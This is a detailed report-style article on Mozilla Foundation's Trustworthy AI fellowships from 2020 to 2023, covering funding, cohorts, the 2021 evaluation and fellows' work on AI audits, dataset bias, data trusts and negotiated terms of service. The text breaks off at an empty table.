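# Mozilla's Trustworthy AI fellowships, 2020–2023

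## How Mozilla chose, paid and placed its fellows

The Mozilla Foundation is an American nonprofit that campaigns, publishes research and funds people outside its own staff. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Between 2020 and 2023 the foundation paid researchers, technologists and activists, whom it called fellows, to work on trustworthy AI. In its 2020 white paper, Mozilla used that term for AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. No single program covered all the fellows. Some worked with human rights groups and other civil society organizations, some ran their own projects, and from 2022 a group of established experts held the title of Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI.

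Mozilla's fellowships predate its interest in AI. It began placing technologists in outside organizations in 2011, and from 2016 it worked toward what it called internet health, which covered privacy, security, openness and inclusion online. Mozilla defined fellowships as funding for people and awards as funding for projects. Its Fellowships and Awards department ran both and reported its spending on them as one sum, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the fellowships alone cost.

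### How AI became the theme

In the third quarter of 2018, the foundation's staff began drafting five to ten candidates for a single "impact goal" that would tie together its fellowships, campaigns and public arguments for several years. Staff wrote a short analysis of each candidate and took the list to outside partners and to MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival. The executives then settled on a recommendation, which the board discussed on November 15. Expert interviews and a literature review followed in early 2019, so they influenced Mozilla's plans for working on AI more than its decision to choose AI. Mozilla later archived the steps on its public wiki.

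Mozilla first called the goal "better machine decision making". In *Foundation/AITheoryofChange*, a planning page from 2019, staff explained that they had picked AI because it was the next generation of computing and internet technology. They assumed that a good outcome would take deliberate effort, but not that AI would do harm. They set out to write a theory of change, a funder's account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants, and planned to take comments from staff, allies and then the public. The decision was up to Mark Surman, who ran the foundation, and the board.

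"Trustworthy AI" replaced the clumsier name. In a draft brief, Mozilla reduced the idea to two principles: human agency should be a core part of how people build AI, and corporate accountability should be "real and enforced". It planned to devote about 60% of its movement-building resources to this goal. By "movement building", Mozilla meant the campaigns, grants and gatherings it used to try to strengthen like-minded groups.

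Mozilla then published the white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, in draft in May 2020 and in final form that December, describing it as more of an action plan than traditional research. In response to comments on the draft from digital rights groups, machine learning experts and policymakers, Mozilla tightened its definitions of "AI" and "consumer technology" and gave more space to racial justice. Mozilla also wrote that it spent $20 million or more each year on movement building and was now focusing that money on trustworthy AI. This seems to be a bigger commitment than the earlier 60%.

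Agency and accountability still headed the list of principles in Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), a summary page, with privacy, fairness and safety added. The same page set out eight challenges:

- concentration of power in a few companies
- invasive data collection
- bias and discrimination
- lack of transparency and accountability
- careless industry norms
- exploitation of workers and the environment
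- the climate cost of computing
- safety and security, by which Mozilla meant attackers exploiting AI systems

Nearly all of this concerned systems that people were already using. The paper was also specifically about consumer technology: phones, social networks, online shops, cars and home assistants. Strictly, that limit excludes AI used by armies, police forces and border agencies, but the fellowships never applied it so narrowly. One fellow of 2019–20, the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar, studied AI and surveillance in migration control, where the people affected are not consumers in any ordinary sense.

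In early 2021 interviews, some funders told evaluators that Mozilla's turn to AI had not resonated because "Mozilla doesn't use AI", and that internet health had been a stronger and more accessible idea. Mozilla recorded that other outsiders saw the turn as another instance of the organization zigzagging.

### Three ways to fund a fellow

Mozilla had three funding models, all still in use when the AI work began. In one, an embedded fellow received a stipend from Mozilla and worked with a civil society group, called the host organization, for the length of the fellowship. Mozilla developed this model with the Ford Foundation, the model's main backer. It was meant to give rights groups technical knowledge and technologists a way into public interest work.

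Around 2017 Mozilla began to favor individuals with big ideas and their own projects. This drew strong applicants, but staff told Mozilla's evaluators that the program had lost track of its goal. Many of these fellows were "more researchers than mobilizers", and working alone did not help them mobilize others. Some staff added that for many years the only internal measure of success seemed to be growth in the number of fellows.

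Mozilla later added Senior Fellows, formerly called fellows in residence. These established experts ran an independent project or led a Mozilla program, such as the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which brought ethics into undergraduate computing courses, or the Data Futures Lab, which backed new ways of governing data. They also advised the staff on whom to fund next.

For embedded fellows, selection started with the hosts. In 2019 organizations had until March 3 to apply for a fellow, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans, and individuals then had until April 8 to send the first part of their own applications. Mozilla asked for three kinds of people: open web activists, who would go to the host organizations; technology policy professionals; and scientists, who would stay at their own research institutions. Its examples of suitable work included tracing how disinformation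 spreads on Facebook and building a tool to find blind spots in cancer-detection algorithms. Mozilla did not explain in these calls how it would rank applicants.

Each host wrote its own wish list, which Mozilla published in *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20*. Access Now, an international digital rights group, wanted research on automation and AI to support its policy positions in Brussels. Consumers International wanted help with a framework for AI accountability in consumer products. European Digital Rights, a network of 42 civil rights groups, asked for skills such as data analysis, campaigning and web development. It wrote more about data protection, surveillance and censorship than about AI, so the official theme was more a preference than a requirement.

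Mozilla's *Fellowships host organization FAQ* set out the terms for the next round of hosts. Fellows signed an agreement with Mozilla, which paid them directly, but they were employees of neither Mozilla nor the host. They could work remotely. On top of the stipend, Mozilla covered travel for the fellowship, health insurance and project expenses, but it gave no help with visas or relocation. It interviewed hosts in April 2020 and planned to name hosts and fellows together in May, for a term from July 2020 to July 2022, but the names did not come out until October.

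### The cohorts

| Start | Track | Fellows | Length | Host organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Open Web (embedded) | 10 | 10 months | AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, European Digital Rights, Digital Freedom Fund, Consumers International, DataEthics, Derechos Digitales, WITNESS, Anti-Defamation League, MIT Co-Creation Studio |
| April 2020 | Trustworthy AI | Number not stated; included Sylvie Delacroix | Not stated | None named |
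| October 2020 | Trustworthy AI | 2 | Not stated | None named |
| October 2020 | Tech and Society (embedded) | 10 | 2020–2022 | Brazil: Ação Educativa, FASE. India: Mahila SEWA Trust. Kenya: Katiba Institute, Poverty Eradication Network. Mexico: Centro Prodh, EQUIS. Arab region: Culture Resource, Legal Agenda, International Media Support with the Febrayer Network |
| March 2022 | Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI | 6 | Up to two years | None named |
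| March 2022 | Senior Fellow in Policy | 1 | Not stated | None named |
| January 2023 | Senior Fellows in Tech Policy | 5 | Up to two years | None named |

The ten Open Web fellows were part of a larger 2019–20 intake that also included policy and science fellows. Besides Molnar, Mozilla placed Anouk Ruhaak with AlgorithmWatch to explore a platform for donating data, Daniel Leufer with Access Now to correct myths about AI, and Harriet Kingaby with Consumers International to study AI-driven advertising. Aurum Linh went to the Digital Freedom Fund to work on litigation over AI, and Francesco Lapenta went to DataEthics to write guidance on AI in finance. The other four were Amelia Winger-Bearskin, Emmi Bevensee, Leil Zahra Mortada and Narrira Lemos de Souza.

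Mozilla left a thinner record of its two small intakes of 2020. The spring intake appears in the University of Birmingham's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed Mozilla Fellow* (2020), a notice dated April 28. In the autumn, Mozilla listed the announcement of two new trustworthy AI fellows in a news round-up, alongside that of the ten Tech and Society fellows.

That larger group had little to do with AI. Ford and Mozilla wanted to add technical strategy to social justice organizations in the Global South, and Mozilla described projects on digital security for Kenyan activists, the rights of artists in the Arab world, and digital readiness for the 1.7 million members of SEWA in India. Only one of the ten project descriptions, by the Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva, mentioned algorithms. One placement is also hard to trace, because a later Mozilla page, *2020-2022 Cohort*, still lists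 Mahila SEWA Trust as a host but has no profile of its fellow, Shemeer Babu.

The 2022 Senior Fellows brought the roster into line with the trustworthy AI theme. Mozilla chose Abeba Birhane to audit datasets, Amber Sinha to work on rules for AI transparency, Apryl Williams to examine racialized algorithms on dating platforms, and Bogdana Rakova to rethink the contracts between people and technology companies. Lori Regattieri would study AI and climate justice, and Neema Iyer the shared governance of data. Brandi Geurkink, the policy fellow, would explore data donation. They joined three Senior Fellows already in post. Deborah Raji was piloting a project on open source audit tools, Crystal Lee led the computer science challenge, and Ruhaak had moved from AlgorithmWatch to the Data Futures Lab.

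For the policy cohort, Mozilla sought fellows with expertise in Africa, Brazil, the European Union or the United States, who would all work remotely. It picked Jasmine McNealy, Julia Keserű, Kristophina Shilongo, Lucy Purdon and Silva, for whom this was a second fellowship. The announcement by Mozilla (2022) is dated Monday, January 9, 2022, but the year is almost certainly a mistake. January 9 fell on a Sunday in 2022 and on a Monday in 2023, and the announcement describes the first Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, who started in March 2022, as already a year into their work. Fellowships could last "up to two years", but not all ran that long. The roster in Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* lists Iyer's term as 2022 alone and Silva's as 2023 to 2025.

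### Stipends and spending

The 2019–20 stipend for researchers and technology activists was $60,000, according to Opportunities for Africans. ECRcentral, a funding database for early-career researchers, gave the same base figure for a ten-month term, or $6,000 a month, plus supplements for childcare and health insurance.

Mozilla's own published average for fellowships that ended in 2019 was $117,000, including stipend and supplements. Individual fellowships ranged from $30,000 to over $150,000. The average cannot be used to work out how much supplements added to the stipend, because it covers an earlier intake and mixes the tracks. It may also include fellows outside the regular cohorts, whose terms ran from one year to more than two.

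The 2022 Senior Fellows' pay is unclear. Mozilla gave no figure in its call for applicants or its announcement of the cohort, though the call referred applicants to a separate job description. The closest comparison is the 2024 call for senior fellows, for which Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* page listed a stipend of $100,000 a year for full-time work, plus personal supplements and project money, over 12 to 24 months.

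The spending totals include awards as well as fellowships but exclude projects tied to sponsorship. Mozilla reported how much went each year to work that advanced its AI goal, and what share of total spending this was. Dividing the amount by the share gives the implied total.

| Year | AI-related spending | Share of total | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3,448,954 | 35% | about $9.9 million |
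| 2020 | $4,482,477 | 63% | about $7.1 million |
| 2021 | $1,640,120 | 66% | about $2.5 million |

Most of the rise in AI's share of spending, which Mozilla called a positive trend, came from cuts elsewhere. From 2019 to 2020, AI spending grew by about $1 million, or 30%, while spending on everything else fell from roughly $6.4 million to $2.6 million, and the total shrank by more than a quarter. Had the total stayed at its 2019 level, the $4.5 million spent on AI in 2020 would have been about 45% of it instead of 63%.

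The $2.5 million in the 2021 row almost certainly doesn't cover a full year's spending. Mozilla included it for context in an evaluation published on October 4 of that year, and didn't say which months it covered. Most of the department's programs had also been paused since November 2020, so the drop doesn't reflect a normal year.

Trustworthy AI was the primary issue for only 21% of the 2020 money, up from zero in 2015. The 63% includes any work that advanced the AI goal in some way. For the 21%, Mozilla gave each program a single tag for its main issue, so a program mainly about, say, digital inclusion would not count even if it also dealt with AI. If both percentages rest on the same total, about $1.5 million went to work that was chiefly about AI in 2020 and another $3 million to work that touched on it. The smaller figure is the better guide to how far Mozilla's funding had shifted toward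 AI, which it had just declared its central theme.

### The 2021 evaluation and the redesign

In November 2020 Mozilla hired Simply Secure, a design nonprofit, to evaluate five years of fellowships and awards. A Ford Foundation grant paid for the work, according to Mozilla's *Evaluation Roadmap*. Two consultants, Kenrya Rankin and Ayana Byrd, added a narrative that contains the spending figures. Simply Secure held 47 interviews and collected 84 survey responses. According to Mozilla's *Evaluation Process* (2021), 18 of the interviewees were fellows and 32 lived in North America, and only seven responses came from host organizations. The period under review ended in mid-2020, so the evaluation could have covered only two of the cohorts in the table above, the Open Web fellows and the spring 2020 intake in its first months. The findings are best read as a description of the processes that the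 AI fellowships took over from earlier programs.

Most participants liked the fellowship. In Mozilla's *Participant Experience* (2021), many described it as life changing, and they most valued having the time and money to work on a project full time.

Fellows complained about how Mozilla ran the program. They found ten months to a year too short to settle in, do the work and find their next job, and some had to start looking six months before the end. They suggested in Mozilla's *Program Structure* (2021) that two years would allow one year to build something and another to improve it. They also did not know what Mozilla counted as success. A 2019 fellow said Mozilla "needs to sit down and think about what a successful project is".

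Many also sensed favoritism toward Senior Fellows, and some asked what Senior Fellows did. The suspicion had some basis, since staff told Mozilla's evaluators that the leadership had sometimes asked for specific senior appointments without explaining why. For about 40% of the period, the department had neither a vice president nor a director. Senior Fellows often belonged to no cohort and felt they missed the full fellowship.

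Some hosts treated embedded fellows as ordinary staff and gave them tasks that left little time for their projects, while others assumed they were experts who needed no guidance and left them alone. Pay made these problems worse, because some stipends were disproportionately high compared with the host's own salaries, and hosts sometimes concluded that they could ask more of those fellows. Mozilla's evaluation *Host Organizations* (2021) notes that Mozilla had largely dealt with the pay problem by then, but does not explain how.

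Mozilla applied some of these lessons immediately when it recruited the 2022 Senior Fellows. According to its *Reflecting on the Past, Building for the Future*, Mozilla wrote the role's first job description, tied the focus areas to its own goals, let applicants propose their own timelines and put the fellows in a cohort. The cohort addressed the isolation of earlier Senior Fellows. Terms of up to two years addressed the complaint about length, although Mozilla had planned two-year terms for the Tech and Society fellows before the evaluation began.

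An open call with a written role description also made favoritism harder. Geurkink was a senior manager of advocacy at Mozilla before she took the policy post, and the open call for policy fellows came later. Mozilla did not say how it had selected her.

The redesign only partly defined success. By linking focus areas to its goals, Mozilla told applicants what it wanted to fund, but not how it would judge the results. Mozilla was more specific by the 2024 call, which required a work plan with clear objectives and outputs, regular reports and a final report. To address the "cliff" that fellows faced when the money stopped, the department's director, Hanan Elmasu, promised an alumni program and more support during and after the fellowship (Byrd and Rankin, 2021, *Management Response*).

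The new senior posts did least to fix the problems with host organizations. *Key Opportunities* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) includes the evaluators' suggestion that each embedded fellow should have a working agreement and a job description within the host organization. Mozilla named no hosts for the senior cohorts of 2022 and 2023, so those appointments did not test the suggestion.

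## Fellows who tested AI systems, datasets and claims

Mozilla did not tell its fellows how it would judge their results, so their work is the best evidence on the program. Three of the best-known fellows checked AI against its makers' claims. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how outsiders can audit AI systems and what stops them. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist based in Ireland, examined the data that developers use to train image models. Frederike Kaltheuner, a tech policy fellow in 2019–20, edited a book about AI that does not do what its sellers promise.

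### Raji and the outside auditors

In a launch post for the Mozilla Foundation, Raji defined audits as "evaluations with an expectation for accountability". By this definition, an auditor measures whether a system meets a standard or does what its maker claims, and someone with power over the system then has to answer for the result. The consequences can range from a small redesign to a recall.

Internal auditors, including hired consultants, can usually see the whole system before its release. They check it against the company's principles and legal duties, partly to limit the company's liability. External auditors, such as journalists, academics, lawyers and activists, want to reduce harm to the people they represent. They seldom see inside the system, so they study its outputs and rely on publicity or the law to force change. Raji found that they mostly worked in isolation, with tools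 they had built themselves or borrowed from other uses.

Raji began the Open Source Audit Tooling project at Mozilla in February 2022 to fix this. The project aimed to map the existing tools, find out what was missing and encourage people to build it, preferably as open source software. According to Raji's CV, the team grew to three research collaborators and two assistants.

Mozilla and Deb Raji give different dates for Raji's fellowship. The Mozilla Foundation's author page, *Deb Raji*, lists Raji as a 2020 fellow. Raji's CV lists a trustworthy AI fellowship from 2021 to 2023 and a senior technology fellowship from 2021 to 2025 at $120,000 a year. The later start is more likely, because Raji wrote in the launch post that work with Mozilla began in the fall of 2021.

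### What auditors have and what they lack

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), the project's survey, catalogued 390 tools and drew on interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. Raji and Birhane were two of the five authors. The team counted as a tool almost anything an auditor might use, including checklists and statements of principle. It started with 148 tools from sources such as academic studies, news articles and government reports, then added 242 more by September 2023 through keyword searches and links. The 27 interviews covered 24 organizations, including large technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

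The team sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people would use them.

| Stage | What the tools do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems worth auditing and collect reports of harm | 43 |
| Standards | Supply principles, checklists and documentation to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give auditors controlled access to a company's data or models | 12 |
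| Data collection | Gather evidence independently, for example by scraping websites | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain a model's outputs | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Help people act on the results | 13 |

The numbers add up to 412, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage. The paper also has a second set of slightly higher counts with the same pattern. There were 300 entries for standards and performance analysis, and only 58 for finding harms, communicating results and acting on them.

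The number of tools is a poor measure of need, though. Seventy-five of the standards tools were principle statements or similar documents, which take little effort to write, and auditors still found the available standards too vague or too narrowly focused on fairness. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for cleaning and managing audit data, although one government auditor estimated that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the job. They also found no public registry of audit reports.

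Lack of access to data was among the most frequent complaints. Companies decide whether to give auditors access and on what terms, and some require auditors to disclose their plans in advance, which gives the company time to prepare. One interviewee said that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for data that auditors relied on because AI developers were scraping it for training. For-profit companies had built 75% of the transparency tools in the survey, compared with 19% of the tools for independent data collection.

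Auditors who gather their own data face other problems. Their scrapers break constantly, and the auditors may risk prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for violating a website's terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company initially suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked when the commission called the claim inaccurate. One journalist told the team that an exemption from the computer fraud law would help more than any access platforms might be forced to offer, and thought inside access "can actually be a trap", since a system's outputs are what affect people.

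Better software makes scraping easier, but it can't compel a company to hand over data or protect an auditor from a lawsuit. Raji's team took these problems to regulators in three policy comments. By Raji's account, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the European Commission each cited one in later reports. The comment to the Commission dealt with access to data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The citations suggest some influence, but they don't show that either body changed its rules as a result.

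The survey is also largely limited to Western auditing. The team recruited interviewees through its professional networks, held 22 of the 27 interviews in North America and the other five in Europe, and searched mainly in English. It described its funder only as "a prominent U.S.-based foundation", which could be Mozilla or the MacArthur Foundation, which awarded Raji a $500,000 grant in 2022. Mozilla paid for Raji's time on the project, but it is unclear who paid for the rest of the study.

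### The audit tool awards

Raji's team also advised on two rounds of the Mozilla Technology Fund, which funds open source projects and is separate from the fellowships. The 2022 round went to five teams working on bias and transparency in AI. For the next round, Mozilla asked specifically for audit tools (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) and announced eight winners, with up to $50,000 for each (Mozilla Foundation, 2023).

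Four of the eight collected evidence from outside the companies, which is where auditors had the most trouble:

- Check First, in Finland, used devices in volunteers' homes to simulate users and record what platforms recommended to them. It planned to add 14 devices in seven French-speaking countries.
- AI Forensics, in France, was making its tools for investigating TikTok and YouTube easier for other researchers to use.
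- Wonyoung So wanted to collect tenant screening reports from renters, to work out how landlords' screening services judge people.
- The Workers' Algorithm Observatory gathered data from gig workers about the apps that manage them.

The other four went to kinds of tools that were already plentiful in the survey. Two teams built software for evaluating models, one wrote risk checklists, and one designed a way to document how a system's behavior compares with its designers' expectations. Mozilla chose the projects before the survey was finished, which may explain why only half addressed gaps identified in the survey.

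### Birhane's comparison of two datasets

LAION is a nonprofit that publishes huge lists of links to images on the web, each paired with the text that accompanied the image. Developers used these lists to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI and Google kept their comparable datasets private, so LAION's were among the few outsiders could check.

Some developers of such datasets argue that sheer size makes up for poor quality, because errors in one place are corrected by good examples elsewhere. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, put a version of this idea to the test. They compared LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs of images and text, with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion, in four steps:

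1. They took 100,000 random rows from every file in each dataset. LAION-400M came in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128, so this gave them 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.
2. They ran the captions through Pysentimiento, an open source program that recognizes racist and misogynistic language. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive.
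3. They flagged every caption with at least one score above 0.5.
4. They divided the number of flagged captions by the number sampled and multiplied by 100. They called the result the hate content rate.

The rate was 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure of "nearly 12%" is deliberately cautious, since it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling.

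When Mozilla Foundation (2023) publicized the paper, it wrongly wrote that the larger dataset had "12% more instances of hate". The 12% refers to the rate, while the estimated number of flagged captions rose more than sixfold, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mostly because the dataset was much bigger.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title, because two datasets are not enough to establish a scaling law and these two differed in more than size. LAION had filtered both with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, but required a score of at least 0.3 for the smaller dataset and only 0.28 for the larger. Birhane and colleagues noted this difference and suggested that LAION might also have drawn on worse parts of the web. Either explanation would make looser curation the problem, which a developer could avoid while still collecting more data. But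 the researchers suspected that LAION had relaxed the filter to reach a target size, in which case the push for scale would still have contributed to the problem.

The classifier can show that the language in the larger dataset shifted toward the kind it scores as hateful, but not how many captions a human reader would call hateful. One caption that passed the threshold, with an aggression score of 0.517, was a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his pants. False alarms matter a great deal when the overall rate is so low. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, those errors would account for about a third of the flags in the smaller dataset. False alarms would explain the increase only if they were more common in the larger dataset, which nobody has ruled out. The team knew of no research on how well the classifier handles different varieties of English, and asked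 others to repeat the work with different classifiers.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a second version of the study, checked how well LAION's safety scores, which rate images for explicit content, also catch hateful text. Among images that passed as safe, 0.24% of captions were still likely to be hateful, about 70% of the rate in the whole sample (0.344%). Some captions describing sexual violence against women came with inoffensive pictures. The team recommended filtering both the images and the text, which is sound advice whether or not the dataset's size causes the problem.

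### From datasets to models

For the first paper, the team also tested models trained on the two datasets. They used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which paid volunteers wear identical gray T-shirts and have neutral expressions. Each model chose the best match for each face from eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. All except "human being" came from OpenAI's bias test of CLIP.

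| Result for models of the same design | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All faces labeled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labeled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labeled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

Birhane and colleagues conceded that different labels, wording or model design could easily reverse these dramatic results, and a different model design did reverse them in their next study.

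In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models. In the larger models, training on more data raised the probability of the "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it lowered the probability by 20% and 47%, respectively. These figures are probably percentage points, since the earlier figures for Black men amount to a rise of 63 points. More data made the models less likely to label people as apes. Mozilla Foundation (2024) nevertheless stated as a general rule that models trained on larger datasets are more likely to classify people of color as criminals.

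Even the result for larger models rests on little evidence. The 14 models were variants of a handful of designs. Only one design counted as large, and only one of its three variants had been trained on the bigger dataset. The two studies undermine the assumption that more data will remove racial bias, but they don't establish that more data generally makes it worse.

Mozilla fairly clearly helped pay for Birhane's part in this work, but it is unclear whether it paid for anyone else's. The first paper's acknowledgements name no funder, and those of *Into the LAION's Den* name only a US National Science Foundation grant to a coauthor. But Mozilla had chosen Birhane to audit datasets and promoted the first paper as a fellow's research, so the stipend almost certainly covered Birhane's time. By the time the 2024 study was released, Mozilla was calling Birhane a senior advisor, and the fellowship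 may have already ended.

### What happened to the LAION datasets

LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en, on December 19, 2023, because of suspected child sexual abuse material rather than hateful captions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 1,008 links to such material in it. LAION responded that it had built rigorous filters before publishing its data (LAION, 2023), but later acknowledged that the filters had missed some links (LAION, 2024).

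In August 2024, LAION released a revised collection, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and two child protection organizations. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million image-text pairs, 3% of the original, to remove most explicit images.

LAION credited Thiel's report with prompting the revision, which targeted abuse material, children's private information and explicit images. The stricter version should also contain fewer hateful captions, because in the sample for *Into the LAION's Den*, about 6% of captions on images that LAION's filter rated unsafe were likely to be hateful, against 0.24% for the rest. But most of the captions that worried Birhane accompanied images the filter rated safe, so they are probably still in the dataset.

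Birhane and Thiel could audit LAION's data only because LAION had published it. Companies that kept their data secret avoided this kind of scrutiny, which gives developers a reason to withhold data unless regulators require access.

### Kaltheuner's *Fake AI*

Raji and Birhane had both already contributed to *Fake AI* (2021), a book edited by another Mozilla fellow, Kaltheuner. It has more than 20 contributors from several disciplines and countries, and includes Birhane's chapter "Cheap AI", Raji's "The bodies underneath the rubble" and an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about AI "snake oil". The book came out the year after Kaltheuner's fellowship, so Mozilla may have supported some of the editing.

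The book argues that fake and deeply flawed AI is rampant, that its developers rely on lazy and harmful assumptions, and that the resulting injustices are connected. Kaltheuner's main examples are systems that supposedly predict whether someone is a criminal or what their sexual orientation is. One can object that such a product doesn't work, or that nobody should use it even if it did, and progress in AI can answer only the first objection.

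In some areas it has. The publisher's summary referred to the "rise and fall of AI hype", but the fall was brief, since image generators found a mass audience the following year. AI has become so much more capable since 2021, in fields from programming to mathematics, that dismissing the technology in general as hype would now be a mistake.

The objection to reading character from faces has held up much better. A larger model can find more patterns in a photograph, but a face doesn't show what a person has done. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on larger datasets come closer to the biased impressions people form of faces. Reproducing these prejudices more closely doesn't make a model better at judging character. Birhane's team noticed something similar in its first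 study, where the "criminal" label seemed to go with the volunteers' facial proportions and prominent cheekbones.

Sexual orientation is a harder case because hairstyle, makeup and the choice of photograph can all carry real clues, so a model might do better than chance without learning anything from the shape of a face. Greater accuracy would not make such a tool more acceptable, and would make it more dangerous in a country that punishes same-sex relationships.

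## Fellows who designed protections for people affected by AI

Five other fellows worked on giving people a say over the systems used to judge them, which proof of harm alone doesn't do. Anouk Ruhaak wanted people to pool the rights over their data, and Bogdana Rakova wanted them to help write the contracts that technology companies now draft alone. Amber Sinha drew on the rules that bind public officials. The other two fellows studied groups with little bargaining power. Apryl Williams studied dating app users who face racial bias, and Petra Molnar studied people crossing borders.

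### Ruhaak and data trusts

In *Data Trusts*, Ruhaak (2019) argued that the right to consent does little for a person acting alone. Ruhaak gave the example of a passenger who objects to something Uber does. The passenger can delete the app, but Uber will hardly notice, and the passenger may lose the only way to get to work.

In a later essay, Ruhaak argued that better privacy settings can't protect people from what others' data reveals about them. If half of the patients with a certain cancer share their medical data, researchers or insurers can infer much about the other half, who never agreed to this. Ruhaak wanted individuals to decide about data that concerns only them and that they can change, such as phone numbers. For data that nobody can change, such as DNA, governments might have to forbid some uses. For data between these extremes, Ruhaak wanted groups to decide together.

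A data trust is one way to organize this:

1. People hand their data, or their legal rights over it, to a trustee, which can be a person or an organization.
2. The trustee manages it for a specific purpose and on behalf of beneficiaries, who can be the same people or society at large.
3. The trustee decides who may use the data and on what terms.
4. If a user breaks the terms, the trustee can cut off access.

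The trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the beneficiaries' interests first, so Ruhaak's version rules out trustees with a profit motive. In the example from AlgorithmWatch's *Data Trusts* (2020), a cancer patient lets a trustee decide which researchers may use the patient's data. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists of ethical principles lack this enforceable duty.

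Ruhaak compared data trusts to trade unions, because a trustee could threaten to withdraw many people's data from Uber at once. But riders can't withhold their data while using the service as strikers withhold their labor, because Uber collects trip data by providing rides. A trustee would have to use the riders' legal rights for them, for example by demanding that Uber delete their records. AlgorithmWatch and Ruhaak therefore drew up questions for a lawyer, Michael Funke, about what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would allow.

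In *Die Vereinbarkeit von Data Trusts mit der Datenschutzgrundverordnung (DSGVO)*, Funke (2020) found that data trusts are partly compatible with the GDPR. In an ordinary English trust, the founder gives up the property completely, the trustee becomes its legal holder, and the beneficiaries can take action if the trustee misuses it. Funke concluded that nobody can transfer GDPR rights in this way, because they belong to the person the data describes and giving them away would mean giving up all protection of one's personal data.

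A trustee could instead act as a representative. Ruhaak's later essay fits this model better, since it compares the trustee to a manager whom a landowner hires to decide who may enter the land. The owner can take back control at any time. The GDPR lets certain organizations represent people in challenging unlawful data processing but has no general rule on representation, and German legal scholars disagree about whether one person can consent for another. Funke thought a trust could make a defensible case for consenting on people's behalf and still lose in court. In Germany, the trust might also need a permit to provide legal services.

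The cancer patient is one of the harder cases. For ordinary data, a trust might be able to rely on a contract or on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that doesn't require consent. Health data usually requires consent. If a trustee can't consent on the patient's behalf, it has to keep asking the patient, which defeats much of the purpose of a trust.

Funke's preferred solution was to add a new role to the GDPR for organizations that hold and exercise other people's data rights. Regulators could also help by clarifying what representatives may do. Ruhaak similarly wanted people to have the right to let a fiduciary manage their data rights, and pointed out that Californians could already appoint an agent to request their data or have it deleted. *On regulation for data trusts*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, recommended letting certified consumer services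 give or refuse consent on their users' behalf.

Data trusts have been slow to catch on. Ruhaak planned to explore the idea with AlgorithmWatch's data donation platform and CoverUS, an American health startup. In December 2020, AlgorithmWatch reported that Germany still had no working data trust and that it had not decided whether to set one up for its own project. The Mozilla Foundation later published a guide to German data law. The two "particularly promising" approaches it chose for case studies were data cooperatives, which their members run, and data altruism, the voluntary sharing of data for the public good.

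*Terms of Care* (2026) says the legal and practical challenges remain substantial and mentions a concern that trusts could reinforce existing inequalities of power where data protection authorities lack resources. A duty of loyalty does little good if nobody has the resources to enforce it. Ruhaak wanted members to be able to replace their decision-makers easily, as voters can, but members would first have to notice that something was wrong.

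### Rakova's negotiated terms of service

Terms of service are contracts that users can only accept or reject. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) describes a collection of 861 versions of these terms from 50 platforms. Their average length rose from about 2,100 words in 1999 to 10,600 in 2025, and companies changed their terms an average of 1.4 times a year, without negotiating with users.

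In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Shelby and Ma (2023) proposed that companies write these agreements with the communities their systems affect. They built on "algorithmic reparation", an idea Williams had helped develop, which calls on developers to recognize and repair structural inequality.

The team tried out its framework on a chatbot planned by Kwanele, a South African organization that helps women and children report gender-based violence. The chatbot would explain the law, guide people through reporting and respond to users in distress. In an online workshop, 15 experts on AI transparency and accountability, including Kwanele staff, split into five groups, one for each part of the framework. The right-hand column below draws on the Mozilla Foundation's account of the workshop, *Designing Critical Feminist Interventions*.

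| Part of the framework | What a company would do | What the workshop discussed |
|---|---|---|
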